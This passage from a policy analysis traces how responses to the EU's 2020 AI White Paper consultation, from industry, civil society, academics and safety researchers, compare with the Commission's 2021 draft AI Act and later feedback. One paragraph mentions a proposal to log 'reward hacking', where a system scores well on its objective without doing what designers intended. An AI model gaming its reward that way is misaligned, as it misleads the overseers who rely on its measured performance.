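Businesses scored lower than every other group on both measures, by statistically significant margins. But a 4 on the form meant "important", so even businesses, on average, favoured mandatory requirements. The type of organisation explained slightly less than a fifth of the variation in either score, so individual companies could still score high and individual NGOs low.

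The gaps also varied by question. Compared with academic institutions, business was 0.60 points less concerned about AI that takes actions nobody can explain, but only 0.24 points less concerned about safety. Among the requirements, the gap was widest for human oversight, at 0.55 points, and narrowest for information about a system's purpose, at 0.23.

Technology companies and their associations were about 0.4 points less concerned than other businesses, though the evidence for this difference is weak. The preprint's text and regression table label the two groups in opposite ways, so the direction of the difference is also uncertain. The two groups scored about the same on stringency, at 4.06 and 4.22. Tallberg and colleagues suggested that technology firms may want rules because rules make their market predictable, but the questionnaire did not ask about motives.

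They also expected business and other organisations to be further apart in countries with a strong AI industry, because companies there have more to gain from a common European market and campaigners are more likely to have met the technology's problems already. They measured the industry's strength with the commercial part of the Global AI Index, which combines 17 indicators such as the number of AI companies per head and start-up funding. From the bottom to the top of that scale, the predicted business score fell from about 4.1 to 3.8 for concern and from 4.4 to 4.1 for stringency, while scores for other organisations rose slightly. Their published coefficients imply that the gap in concern grows from about 0.3 points to 0.9.

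They concluded that the data supported this expectation for both scores. In their regression table, the effect of the AI industry on the gap is statistically significant for concern. The estimated effect for stringency is the same size but not significant, so the claim that a strong AI industry divides opinion on regulation has weaker support.

The basic difference between business and other respondents held in every check. It appeared in separate analyses of each question, and it remained after allowing for differences between countries, leaving out groups based in Belgium, or adding respondents from outside the EU. It also did not result from grouping companies with their associations.

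These checks can't supply information that the ratings leave out. "Stringency" records how important an organisation found a requirement, and two organisations that both gave human oversight a 5 may have favoured very different rules. One may have wanted a person to approve every decision, and the other a stop button. Many non-business organisations also had ratings so close to the maximum of 5 that the scale could hardly distinguish degrees of strong support among them.

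Excluding the 460 unidentified replies may also have affected the results. Many probably came from citizens, who were outside the study, but some must have come from organisations, and those that withheld their names may have held different views from those that gave them. Tallberg and colleagues were cautious about generalising beyond the organisations that took part. They noted that some organisations may have expressed their preferences through other channels. A company that met an official instead of answering the questionnaire, for example, would not appear in the data.

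## What industry, civil society, academics and safety researchers proposed in 2020

Respondents explained the rules they wanted more fully in written answers and position papers than in the ratings. Eight detailed responses from industry, civil society, academics and safety-focused groups can be compared on the same questions: how much the law should cover, what counts as high-risk, what to ban, who should check systems, and who should oversee the law. These eight are a tiny share of the replies, so they show which arguments reached the Commission but not how common each one was.

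Two of the eight came from the trade associations DigitalEurope (2020) and AmCham EU. For civil society, Valenti and Beltrà answered on behalf of the Open Society European Policy Institute, the Brussels policy arm of a network of foundations. Access Now (2020), a digital rights organisation, sent a 15-page paper. Among the academics, Bryson (2020) published the answers she gave as a professor of technology and ethics in Berlin in *Regulating AI as a pervasive technology*. Schneider, Clément and colleagues, four legal experts working on projects for the European Law Institute, gave their own views, not the institute's, in *Response to the public consultation on the White Paper*.

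Two of the responses focused on safety. The Centre for the Governance of AI, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, submitted *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues submitted *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* (2020). Their group included Cambridge researchers on existential risk and the future of intelligence, but they introduced themselves simply as academics. The camps overlapped in other ways too. The founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), which also replied, was an engineer at Microsoft.

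| Respondent | Systems with new duties | Bans | Checks before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigitalEurope | High-risk uses, narrowly defined | None proposed | Self-assessment or existing sector procedures |
| AmCham EU | High-risk uses | None proposed | Self-assessment |
| Valenti and Beltrà | All uses that present risks to people | A list, including biometric identification | Independent human rights impact assessment |
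| Access Now | All AI | Eight kinds of use | Human rights impact assessment for every system |
| Schneider and colleagues | High-risk uses, with general principles for all AI | A list of forbidden practices | Impact assessment for public bodies |
| Bryson | All software | None proposed | Left to companies, under strict liability |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | High-risk uses, taking account of scale | None proposed | Outside body |
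| Belfield and colleagues | High-risk uses, with more added over time | Moratorium on biometric identification | Outside body |

### How much software the law should cover

Google filed a 45-page response on 28 May 2020. It complained that the Commission's definition of AI "effectively puts all contemporary software potentially in scope", as the news site Rappler reported. Bryson thought the law should do this. "Just regulate software in general!", she wrote. She argued that AI is now so widespread that nobody can always tell which products contain it, and that arguing about it is a waste of time. As an example, she said Google had claimed that its products improved when it "started using AI", although web search had always been an AI technology.

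DigitalEurope and Bryson both wanted AI and other technologies to be treated alike, but disagreed about how to do it. DigitalEurope preferred to rely on existing laws and was wary of extending product safety rules to standalone software. It warned that rules specific to AI could push companies towards worse methods that were easier to get approved. Bryson wanted to extend product law to all software, with strict liability, under which companies pay for damage they cause even if they were not at fault.

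Schneider and colleagues divided AI risks by type of harm. "Physical" risks are deaths, injuries and damage to property, where AI mostly adds to dangers that the law already deals with. The public needs self-driving cars that don't kill people, and has little use for an explanation of whom a car would choose to hit. "Social" risks, such as discrimination, manipulation and total surveillance, are much more specific to AI, and Schneider and colleagues thought duties on training data, explanations and human oversight should apply to these.

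This would have excluded most AI in healthcare, transport and energy, the White Paper's leading examples, from the new framework. DigitalEurope wanted a similar exclusion for medical devices, machinery and vehicles, because EU approval procedures already covered them. But DigitalEurope saw "little to no gaps" in the existing safety and liability rules, whereas Schneider and colleagues wanted a thorough update, including strict liability for some new machines.

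Civil society groups worried that the law would cover too little. Valenti and Beltrà argued that a law limited to high-risk uses would miss important applications, and they wanted a separate regime for public authorities because of the state's duty to protect human rights. Access Now went further and wanted to require anyone developing or deploying an AI system, in any field, to show first through a human rights impact assessment that it did not violate human rights. It accepted that some assessments would find no risk, but did not say how much work a company would have to do for a harmless system such as a spam filter.

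Access Now and AlgorithmWatch jointly asked for public registers of automated decision-making systems, a request AlgorithmWatch also made in *Our response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*. Each entry would state the system's purpose, logic and developer. Registration would be compulsory for all public-sector systems and for private ones that significantly affect people. The request is specific enough to look for in later drafts, but a match could not be credited to one group, because Valenti and Beltrà asked for public-sector registers in very similar words.

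### Disputes over the high-risk test

The White Paper's test for high-risk AI combined sector and use. Schneider and colleagues wanted to drop the sector and, for private companies, judge risk "exclusively on the basis of the nature of the application". They named recruitment, the allocation of places in education, credit scoring and personalised pricing as high-risk. DigitalEurope wanted to keep the sector as a first filter but put the specific use at the centre. It also pointed out that the test was circular, since it defined an application as high-risk if "significant risks" were likely to arise from it.

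AmCham EU also wanted a focus on specific uses. The Scottish Government's *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence* called the test clear, but so simple that complex uses might be hard to classify. The two safety-focused groups defended the test most strongly. Both called it reasonable, and Belfield and colleagues' main recommendation was to "keep this proposed framework and not water it down".

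Belfield and colleagues and DigitalEurope disagreed on two details that would decide how many systems the law covered. One was whether harm had to be physical or material. DigitalEurope's most specific request was to "remove the concept of 'immaterial damages' from scope of risk definition", arguing that the term was vague enough to include emotional distress. Belfield and colleagues wanted to keep "significant immaterial damage" because it covers discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to reputation. Without immaterial damage, the definition would have left out most of the harms that concerned civil society.

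Respondents also disagreed about whether a company's own precautions should lower its system's risk class. DigitalEurope said they should, and listed human oversight, monitoring and staff training among the factors to consider. Belfield and colleagues said they should not, because precautions are how a system meets the requirements once it has been classed as high-risk. For example, if a bank's staff reviewed every loan decision its software suggested, DigitalEurope's approach might exempt the bank from the high-risk rules. Under Belfield and colleagues' approach, the software would still be high-risk, and the review would help it meet the requirements.

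DigitalEurope and Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI both wanted to define risk by combining the probability of harm with its severity, but for opposite reasons. DigitalEurope worried that officials would look only at severity and regulate very unlikely dangers. The Centre worried that a test based on what was "likely" would miss catastrophes, which are usually unlikely, and gave AI in nuclear power plants as an example. The formula addresses both concerns. A hypothetical fault with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of injuring 100,000 people would cause as many injuries on average as one certain to injure ten people every year.

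Few respondents defended having only two levels of risk. Belfield and colleagues suggested several tiers, as in the German scheme mentioned in the White Paper. Bryson thought that risk was "a smooth continuum that can change quickly". Access Now warned that a rigid line between high and low risk would tempt companies to classify themselves as low-risk. It said this had happened under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which lets organisations that handle data judge their own risk. DigitalEurope did not ask for more levels, but objected to a fixed list of measures for every high-risk system. A factory's collision detector, for example, does not need the ethnically diverse training data that a system for judging people might require.

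AmCham EU was the exception and explicitly supported two levels. The critics agreed on the problem but proposed very different remedies. Access Now wanted some scrutiny of everything, DigitalEurope wanted lighter duties where the context allowed, and Bryson wanted no official categories.

### Red lines, a blacklist and a moratorium

Access Now proposed to ban any use of AI where no safeguard or remedy could put things right. It listed eight:

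- "indiscriminate biometric surveillance and biometric capture and processing in public spaces", or with wearable devices;
- AI as the sole judge of who gets essential public services;
- analysis of emotions or sensitive traits, such as race or disability, in the delivery of essential services;
- predictions about people's behaviour that significantly affect them, as in predictive policing;
- AI at national borders, or tests of it on marginalised groups;
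- autonomous lethal weapons and other systems that pick targets for lethal force;
- mass-scale scoring of citizens;
- systems based on bad science, such as those that infer sexual orientation from a face.

As an example of the last of these, Access Now pointed to iBorderCtrl, a project that received €4.5 million of EU money and was meant to detect lies by asking travellers 13 questions in front of a webcam.

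EDRi's *Can the EU make AI "trustworthy"?* (2020), a statement by a network of digital rights groups, has a shorter list of five, all of which are also on Access Now's list, some in the same words. EDRi quoted Access Now's policy manager, Fanny Hidvegi, in support. The two groups were evidently working together, so their lists were not independent requests. Autonomous weapons, citizen scoring and facial recognition had already been among the red lines that the Commission's expert group, which included Hidvegi, dropped in 2018. Valenti and Beltrà were less specific about what their list should contain, apart from biometric identification, and wanted the Commission to consult the most affected groups about it.

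Schneider and colleagues also proposed a list of bans, modelled on EU consumer law, which names unfair commercial practices that are always forbidden and adds a general clause to catch similar ones. A blacklist of AI practices could cover manipulation, exploitation of vulnerabilities, total surveillance, some kinds of discrimination, and scoring based on people's most intimate characteristics. Companies would be free to do everything else without extra paperwork, which would help small firms most. Schneider and colleagues admitted that such a list is hard to draft and makes for poor public relations. Their full proposal combined the blacklist with general principles for all AI and detailed rules for high-risk applications only.

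The trade associations did not adopt this business-friendly argument for bans. AmCham EU wanted to allow biometric identification in public places, with guidance to give people confidence in it. DigitalEurope argued that data protection law and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights already applied, and that the technology could help find missing children, but it called for a democratic debate about government agencies using the technology.

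Microsoft's *Sharing the benefits of AI-driven growth* (2019) called legislation on facial recognition "urgently required" a year before the consultation closed. Rather than a ban, Microsoft asked for a framework that would still let people use the technology.

The safety-focused groups were more moderate on this subject than civil society. The Centre for the Governance of AI proposed no bans. Belfield and colleagues chose the questionnaire option that would bar biometric identification in public places until the EU had a specific guideline or law. They compared this with moratoria in biology, such as the recombinant DNA moratorium discussed at the Asilomar conference.

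### Who should check the systems

The safety-focused groups were among the strictest on checks before sale. The Centre for the Governance of AI wrote that self-assessment would be neither sufficient nor fair for systems that could cause catastrophes. Belfield and colleagues did not want companies "marking their own homework" and cited Volkswagen, Boeing, Google and Amazon as cases where self-assessment had failed. They wanted independent testing centres, no exemption for systems already in use, and only limited confidential trials, coordinated with the centres. Valenti and Beltrà wanted independent human rights impact assessments before systems went on sale.

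AmCham EU favoured self-assessment, with authorities investigating afterwards where they suspected a problem. DigitalEurope wanted new assessments only for the most serious safety risks, carried out by the companies themselves. It suggested voluntary certification of a company's processes as an alternative to testing each product, so that new software versions would not need new assessments. Google's *Responding to the European Commission's AI white paper* recommended extending existing reviews, such as those for medical products, and using self-assessment for the "(probably) rare" high-risk uses that no existing rules covered.

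Both sides claimed to be protecting small companies. DigitalEurope argued that small firms could not afford repeated outside assessments. Belfield and colleagues argued that small firms would suffer more from having to build their own assessment departments, and that shared testing centres could advise them. Neither side gave cost figures, so both were guessing which option would be cheaper.

Large technology companies also disagreed about mandatory requirements. Foo (2020) reported for Reuters that Google wanted regulators to work with AI practitioners instead of imposing requirements on matters such as training data, which it said would conflict with privacy and copyright law. Belfield and colleagues answered this objection, saying that companies could meet the data requirements while respecting both. Microsoft was more accommodating. In *Trust and Excellence Made in Europe*, Klynge (2020)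 praised the Commission for proposing a framework for high-risk AI. He wrote that the law should require developers to disclose their systems' risks and limitations if they did not do so voluntarily, at least for high-risk uses.

Bryson proposed relying on liability rather than on self-assessment or outside assessment. Companies would decide for themselves how much to invest in safety, knowing that they would have to pay for any damage, and the EU would give them ways to demonstrate due diligence and so limit their liability. Regulators would look for signs of trouble but would not certify systems, because she feared that "oversights" would then become the regulator's fault. She also wanted developers to hand over program code, architectural diagrams and specifications, and complained that the Commission had left code off its list. Her approach leaves it to injured people to sue, which is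 difficult if they don't know that an AI system was involved.

None of the eight respondents asked for an EU regulator for AI with its own powers to investigate and fine. Access Now came closest, proposing independent national centres of expertise and an EU-level coordinator who would publish an annual report. The centres would advise regulators but have no regulatory powers. Access Now reasoned that existing bodies, such as data protection authorities, were best placed to decide individual cases but lacked resources. AmCham EU also described existing regulators as "best placed", but meant those for sectors such as medicine and aviation. Belfield and colleagues were content with the White Paper's plan for a structure that would exchange information and issue guidance.

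### General-purpose systems, scale and incident reports

The White Paper did not mention general-purpose AI, and its test assumed that every application had a sector and a use. The Centre for the Governance of AI warned that systems with "general capabilities that extend across sectors" might therefore escape scrutiny even if they posed more risk than systems confined to one sector. The main text gave a personal assistant as an example, and a footnote cited GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had presented only weeks earlier, and two game-playing systems as signs that AI was becoming more general. But the centre asked the Commission only to clarify how the test would treat such systems, and proposed no duties for their developers.

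Belfield and colleagues proposed that the high-risk requirements "should also apply to suppliers of multi-purpose AI components". They rejected making the company that sells the finished application solely responsible, because the component itself may need testing. Under that alternative, the supplier would only have had to avoid contract terms that got in the company's way. In Zenner's example of a recruitment tool that SAP builds on a model from OpenAI, the proposed rule would have applied to OpenAI as well as SAP. Belfield and colleagues did not say whether a supplier would have to comply before anyone had used its component for something high-risk.

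Industry also recognised this supply chain but wanted to divide the responsibility differently. DigitalEurope asked for special care where companies deliver services through the cloud or an API, a connection that lets other firms' software use a system, because the provider does not control what customers do with the service. It argued that providers should not be liable for uses their contracts excluded. Klynge wanted the law to place each duty on whoever could best fulfil it. Later in 2020 BSA, a software industry association, suggested adapting the GDPR's distinction between the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Deployers of AI would correspond to controllers and developers to processors, so by analogy most duties would fall on deployers.

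Both safety-focused groups wanted the risk assessment to consider how many people a system affects. The Oxford researchers argued that applications used by millions of Europeans every day deserve more scrutiny than those used by hundreds once a week, even if each use is equally risky. Belfield and colleagues gave the example of social media recommendations, which may be harmless to thousands of users but endanger public debate when they reach tens of millions. Access Now, citing AlgorithmWatch, also listed the number of people affected among its criteria for deciding whether a system significantly affects a person, a group or society at large.

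Neither group asked for rules on AI that might escape human control. Belfield and colleagues listed "advanced systems that are difficult to understand and control" among possible future risks, between failures of critical infrastructure and disruption of the economy. In the Oxford submission, the word "superintelligent" appears only in the title of a paper cited in a footnote. The groups may have thought the Commission would not listen, given what had happened to the expert group's passage on long-term concerns, but neither gave this reason in its paper. They asked for measures that would also help against ordinary failures. For example, Belfield and colleagues proposed keeping records of the computing power used to build and test a system, so that auditors could spot unreported work.

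They also asked the Commission to consider "systemic" safety risks, meaning harm from interactions among AI systems. For example, trading algorithms that are safe individually can together cause a sudden market crash, like the "flash crash" of 2010. The final Act instead applies the term "systemic risk" to the most capable general-purpose models, so the shared word is weak evidence that the 2020 request influenced the text.

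The two safety-focused groups closely agreed in asking for incident reporting. Belfield and colleagues wanted developers to keep records of notable bugs, unexpected behaviour and "reward hacking", in which a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers intended. These records could feed into an anonymous shared database. The Oxford researchers proposed a central database for regulators and testing centres. They expected companies to hesitate to report their own failures, so they suggested anonymity, legal requirements or payments for reports.

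Both drew on *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report from earlier in 2020 that Belfield had co-written. This shared source helps explain why they agreed. The Oxford group modelled its incident-reporting proposal on the European Medicines Agency's repository of safety reports from drug companies, so EU officials already knew how such a system worked. That precedent could also explain any duty to report incidents in the eventual law.

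## What the Commission kept in its draft law, June 2020 to April 2021

The questionnaire closed on 14 June 2020, and Commission officials spent the next ten months turning the White Paper into a draft law. They explained their choices in the 2021 impact assessment. Short boxes headed "Stakeholders views" appear beside those choices and report how people answered the questionnaire, but the Commission seldom gives the answers as its reason. In the introduction, the Commission wrote that the European Council, which brings together the heads of government, had entrusted it with the law, that Parliament had requested the law, and that the law was "supported by the results of the public consultation".

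### Who else spoke to the Commission

In summer 2020 the Commission collected more than 130 comments on its early impact assessment, and later listed them among its evidence on the problems with AI. But when it compared options for a law, it quoted figures only from the White Paper consultation, so the summer comments are barely visible in its reasoning.

At the start of October 2020, the European Council asked for a clear definition of high-risk AI. On 20 October, Parliament adopted a resolution recommending a law with binding requirements, a list of high-risk uses, and strict limits on biometric identification in public places. In an informal paper, representatives of 14 governments asked for a voluntary European label. Any of these requests could have caused a change that consultation respondents had also asked for.

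Lobbying continued while the Commission drafted the law. In January 2021 more than 60 NGOs sent the Commission an open letter asking for bans. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that large technology companies pressed the Commission during the initial drafting to let providers assess their own high-risk systems. It also quoted Google describing itself, in private meetings with the Commission, as an "AI first company". This shows that Google had an interest in the rules, but not that the meetings changed any of them.

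The main differences between the White Paper and the draft of 21 April 2021 were these:

| Subject | White Paper | Draft law |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of risk | High-risk and all other AI | Banned, high-risk, transparency duties only, no new duties |
| Test for high risk | Risky sector and risky use, with exceptions | AI in certain regulated products, plus a list of uses |
| Bans | None | Manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities |
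| Remote biometric identification in public places | Special requirements and a public debate | Ban on live use by the police, with three exceptions; other uses high-risk |
| Checks before sale | Conformity assessment, possibly by outside bodies | Self-assessment for most listed uses |
| Public database | None | Listed high-risk systems |
| Other AI | Voluntary quality label | Voluntary codes of conduct |

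### Four levels of risk and a list of uses

The Commission put the draft's four levels together from separate pieces, and it did not mention the scheme of Germany's Data Ethics Commission when it compared the options. Although the levels resemble a concession to the respondents who had recommended that scheme or called two levels too crude, this evidence points against one. The Commission added bans, as well as transparency duties for cases where AI might deceive people. The White Paper had already proposed telling people when they are dealing with a machine, and Parliament wanted labels on deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that AI has altered to show something that never happened.

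The impact assessment's preferred option would have required informing people only about chatbots and deepfakes. The European Commission's draft law, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), added systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data. Access Now had wanted to ban some of these systems, which goes much further than informing people about them. The draft also set the same requirements for every high-risk system, which DigitalEurope had complained about in the White Paper. The German scheme, by contrast, raises the duties step by step.

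The Commission considered binding rules for all AI, close to what Access Now and Bryson had wanted, but rejected them because of the cost. The figures came from its *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The study assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop, and estimated that meeting the rules on data, documentation and information would cost its provider at most about €10,000. The Commission reduced this to between €6,000 and €7,000, roughly 4% of the development cost, because careful companies already do part of the work.

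That estimate leaves out some costs. A provider that did not already test its system for accuracy and robustness would pay up to €10,733 more, doubling the bill. Human oversight would add up to €7,764, mostly paid by the system's users. Industry had warned about the burden without giving figures, and the Commission's answer was reassuring partly because it assumed a well-run company.

The Commission chose a broad definition of AI for its draft law, although at least 11% of large companies and 10% of small and medium-sized ones had called the White Paper's definition too broad. It based the definition on the OECD's and added a list of techniques that it could update. It reasoned that a definition tied to one technology would soon be out of date, and that the EU's trading partners already accepted the OECD's wording.

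The draft replaced the sector-and-use test with the two routes to high-risk status that the Act still uses. The first covered safety components, but only in products that already needed an outside check under EU safety law. The second was a list of uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, policing, migration and border control, and the courts.

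The Commission explained that broad sectors were little help in identifying risky uses. Software that manages court documents is harmless even though justice is a sensitive sector, and a dangerous use can turn up in a sector that seems safe. Schneider and colleagues had made much the same argument in 2020, as had Metzinger and Coeckelbergh. Parliament can't explain the Commission's choice, because its resolution kept the combination of sectors and uses. The choice is therefore one of the better candidates for outside influence, although the Commission named nobody and several critics had made the point.

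The contents of the list are harder to credit to respondents. The list includes three of the four uses that Schneider and colleagues named (recruitment, access to education and credit scoring) but not the fourth, personalised pricing. However, the White Paper had already singled out recruitment, and Parliament's list included recruitment, loans and the assessment of students. Officials did use the consultation directly to find uses to consider. They started with 132 examples of AI from a draft report by ISO, the international standards body, added uses that Parliament and respondents had called high-risk, and screened them all against ten criteria.

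One criterion was whether a system could spread and harm many people, which both safety-focused groups and Access Now had asked the Commission to consider. EU data protection law also treats large-scale processing as riskier, so officials had a precedent. DigitalEurope lost on immaterial harm, because the criteria cover damage to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. It did better on cars and aircraft, where the requirements would not apply directly and the EU would only have to take them into account when it next revised the rules for those products. The Commission attributed this to the structure of those older laws, which often follow international standards.

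The Commission also rejected letting each provider decide whether its system was high-risk. Access Now had warned that companies would classify themselves as low-risk, but the Commission's reason was that companies would face uncertainty and extra cost in working out whether the law applied to them.

### The first bans

The link between requests and the draft text is clearer for the bans. The European Commission cited the NGOs' open letter as a request for bans in general and for a ban on social scoring in particular. It added that its own expert group had recommended a ban on scoring and that Parliament had asked for one. The letter may have added urgency, but the Commission probably didn't need it to consider the idea. For the ban on manipulation, the Commission cited the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and UNICEF's guidance on AI and children.

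The bans in the draft were narrow. It prohibited subliminal techniques, and the exploitation of people's age or disability, only where they distorted behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm, so a system that tricked people into wasting money would usually fall outside the ban. The Commission had considered banning the manipulative profiling of voters and consumers but left that to its proposal for the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, and to existing consumer and data protection law. The ban on scoring people covered public authorities and those acting for them, not private companies scoring people for their own purposes.

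The NGOs had also asked for bans on AI in predictive policing, border control, the allocation of social security benefits, and the assessment of individuals' risk in criminal cases. The Commission refused and put such uses on the high-risk list instead. It argued that requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight would make these systems acceptable, and that the systems could help authorities spend scarce money better and could even reduce discrimination by human officials. The dispute is over whether the harm comes from faulty systems or from the use itself. Better data can correct a risk score that is wrong more often for one ethnic group, but it doesn't address the objection that police shouldn't act on predictions at all.

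On biometric identification, the impact assessment compared a complete ban in public places, no restrictions beyond the ordinary high-risk requirements, and a partial ban with safeguards. Officials rejected the complete ban because it would stop the police from using the technology against, for example, an imminent terrorist threat. They rejected relying on the ordinary requirements because that would leave too much room for abuse. By then, a campaign for a complete ban had registered a European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that the Commission must answer if it gets a million signatures.

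The partial ban only loosely matched what respondents to the consultation had wanted. It could satisfy those who had wanted to wait for specific rules, but not the almost equal number who had wanted a permanent ban. Parliament had asked for a similar partial ban.

The ban in the final draft was narrower than either the impact assessment or Parliament's resolution suggested. It covered only "real-time" identification by the police, with exceptions for finding victims of crime such as missing children, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and tracing suspects in serious crimes. A court or an independent authority normally had to approve each use in advance. The ban did not cover police analysis of recorded footage. It also did not cover identification by shops or stadiums, which Parliament had wanted to rule out. Data protection law still restricted both uses, and the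 draft classed the systems as high-risk.

### Why companies could check themselves

The draft required an outside check for AI in products that already needed one. It also required one for remote biometric identification, unless the provider had followed official technical standards. Providers of the other listed systems, such as software that scores exams or ranks job applicants, would check their own work, keep documents to prove it, and face inspections after the sale.

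The draft combines checks before sale with enforcement afterwards, the option most respondents had chosen. That option did not say who should do the checks before sale, so the Commission could adopt it and still side with industry on that disputed question, although external assessment had slightly more support than self-assessment. The result is close to what AmCham EU had asked for.

The Commission called self-assessment reasonable "given the early phase of the regulatory intervention" and because expertise in auditing AI was only just beginning to build up. Limiting outside checks would also save money. In line with this reasoning, the draft let the Commission extend outside assessment to the other listed uses later, taking into account whether auditors had the capacity.

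In the consultation, Belfield and colleagues had already asked for independent testing centres, which would have built up the missing expertise. The shortage of auditors also affects inspectors, who have to judge the companies' paperwork after the sale and would need much the same skills. The Commission still required outside checks for biometric identification, where it thought the danger to rights especially great. So the shortage explains the Commission's choice only together with a judgment that errors in hiring, education or lending mattered less.

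Industry's request was early and specific enough that it could have influenced the draft, and there is evidence that companies also pressed it privately. But the EU's existing product laws already let many manufacturers check their own products, especially when they follow official standards, and officials modelled the AI rules on those laws. The Commission therefore had its own reasons for the choice, though lobbying may have made it easier.

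Civil society also failed to get a compulsory human rights impact assessment. The Council of Europe and the EU's own Fundamental Rights Agency supported the idea, and Canada already had a version for its public sector. The Commission considered it unnecessary because organisations using high-risk systems would normally have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, which officials thought could be interpreted broadly. The question came up again in Parliament.

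### The database, incident reports and sandboxes

Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, and Valenti and Beltrà had all asked for public registers of the systems that public authorities were using. The draft instead contained an EU-wide database in which providers would register listed high-risk systems before selling them. A resident could learn from it that a product existed, but not whether the local authority had bought it.

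The Commission defended the database as a way to increase trust and help enforcement, and cited the Council of Europe, the OECD and its own expert group in support. It left out products with an AI safety component because some of them, such as medical devices, already had their own registers. The submissions may have influenced the Commission, since they proposed a public register before the draft law did, but the Commission cited other sources and its design suits inspectors better than campaigners.

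Safety-focused groups had asked for incident reporting, and some academics had suggested an incident database. The draft obliged providers to tell national authorities about serious incidents and breaches of fundamental rights, which fell well short of the anonymous shared database that Belfield and colleagues had proposed. The draft also left out their request to cover suppliers of multi-purpose components. The Commission planned to assess each high-risk system for a specific purpose, and a company that substantially changed that purpose would take over the provider's duties.

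Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a product under an authority's supervision before selling it, had modest support in the consultation. At least 19 of the 408 position papers discussed them. The European Commission quoted that number, but it could also point to Council conclusions and at least 12 national AI strategies that supported sandboxes. Governments therefore probably influenced the decision to include sandboxes more than the consultation did. Participating companies would get guidance and some flexibility in how authorities applied the rules, but no exemption from them.

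### The end of the voluntary label

The Commission dropped the voluntary label for lower-risk AI, although half of the respondents had found it useful. The Council had called for a label in June 2020, and Parliament and the 14 governments wanted one too. The Commission feared that a label would be too complex and costly for small companies, that buyers would confuse it with the CE mark that high-risk systems would carry, and that writing standards for so many kinds of AI would take a very long time. It also cited the "mixed reactions" in the consultation.

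The label is the clearest case of the Commission citing respondents' views as a reason for abandoning one of its own proposals. Respondents had favoured the label in the multiple-choice questions, but the Commission's first objection repeats the doubts about cost in the written comments. Parliament and many governments supported the label, so pressure from them, the most obvious other explanation, can be ruled out. Officials may well have reached the same view of the cost on their own, though.

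Instead of the label, the draft encouraged voluntary codes of conduct, which companies or their associations could write. The impact assessment described codes that the Commission would neither approve nor enforce, though a company that falsely claimed to follow one would be committing an unfair commercial practice.

### Liability moved to separate laws

A majority of respondents, and most small companies, had wanted the Commission to adapt the Product Liability Directive to AI, but the draft had no rules on compensation. The Commission wrote that it had decided "at political level" to proceed in stages, with the AI Act first and liability rules expected in late 2021 or early 2022. It had already treated liability in a separate report alongside the White Paper, so the consultation did not cause the split. The Act was meant to reduce the risk of harm, while the liability rules would compensate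 people who were harmed anyway and give companies another reason to comply.

The second stage was a proposal on AI liability, which reached national parliaments only in September 2022. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2022) gave its impact assessment a "positive with reservations" opinion. In 2024 the EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive that covers software, but the Commission withdrew the separate AI liability proposal in 2025.

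## Bans, high-risk rules and fundamental rights, 2021 to 2024

The Commission had received 304 replies when the feedback round on its April 2021 draft closed on 6 August. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, said this was far more than other technology bills had attracted. The White Paper consultation had drawn four times as many, but people could take part in it by ticking boxes, while feedback on the draft had to be written.

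The consultation was open to respondents outside the EU, including the Chinese company Huawei, the British trade association techUK, the UK's data protection regulator and EPIC, an American privacy group. A single reply could represent many organisations, as when AI associations from seven countries answered jointly. Industry probably sent the largest share of the replies, as it did when the Commission later consulted on how to interpret the finished bans. Industry accounted for 47.2% of that later consultation and citizens for 5.74%, according to a 2025 notice by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

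### What industry and campaigners wanted changed

Industry's complaints began with the draft's definition of AI, which covered software made with machine learning, logic-based methods or statistics. techUK told the Commission that this took in statistical packages and even ordinary computer programs, and Huawei and IBM also asked for a narrower definition. In the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission’s regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the seven national associations wrote that almost any software could count as AI, and that a company might escape the bans by achieving the same result with a technique that was not on the list.

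The definition became narrower. The Council's position of December 2022 left out the statistical methods, and the Act has no list of techniques. Its definition depends mainly on whether a system infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. But companies were not the only ones who had asked for a narrower definition. Mesarčík, Soľárová and colleagues made the same objection to the statistical methods on behalf of a Slovak research institute in *Stance on the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament*. Belgium, which unlike IBM and Huawei had a vote in the Council, worried that the definition would cover search engines and risk assessment tools that police forces already used. It raised this in a paper that the Council circulated on 3 November 2021.

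The European Digital SME Alliance told Tech Monitor it worried that the draft relied heavily on technical standards, which small firms rarely have time to help write. Campaigners shared the concern about standards, calling the bodies that write them opaque and dominated by industry. The Alliance also doubted the Commission's cost estimate of about €7,000 per system, because companies would have to pay staff and perhaps consultants to prepare for an assessment.

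Campaigners generally wanted a stricter law. EDRi (2021) asked for more bans, duties on organisations that use high-risk systems as well as those that develop them, and ways for affected people to seek redress. EPIC (2021) wanted data protection authorities to approve every conformity assessment and people to be told in advance when AI would help make decisions about them. Safety-focused groups, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, also replied, and general-purpose AI was among their main concerns.

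### Allies in the data protection authorities

The campaigners had support from inside the EU system. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises the EU institutions' own use of personal data. The Commission had asked them for a formal opinion the day after it published the draft. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021*, adopted on 18 June 2021, the two bodies wrote that the conditions attached to the bans could make them "meaningless in practice".

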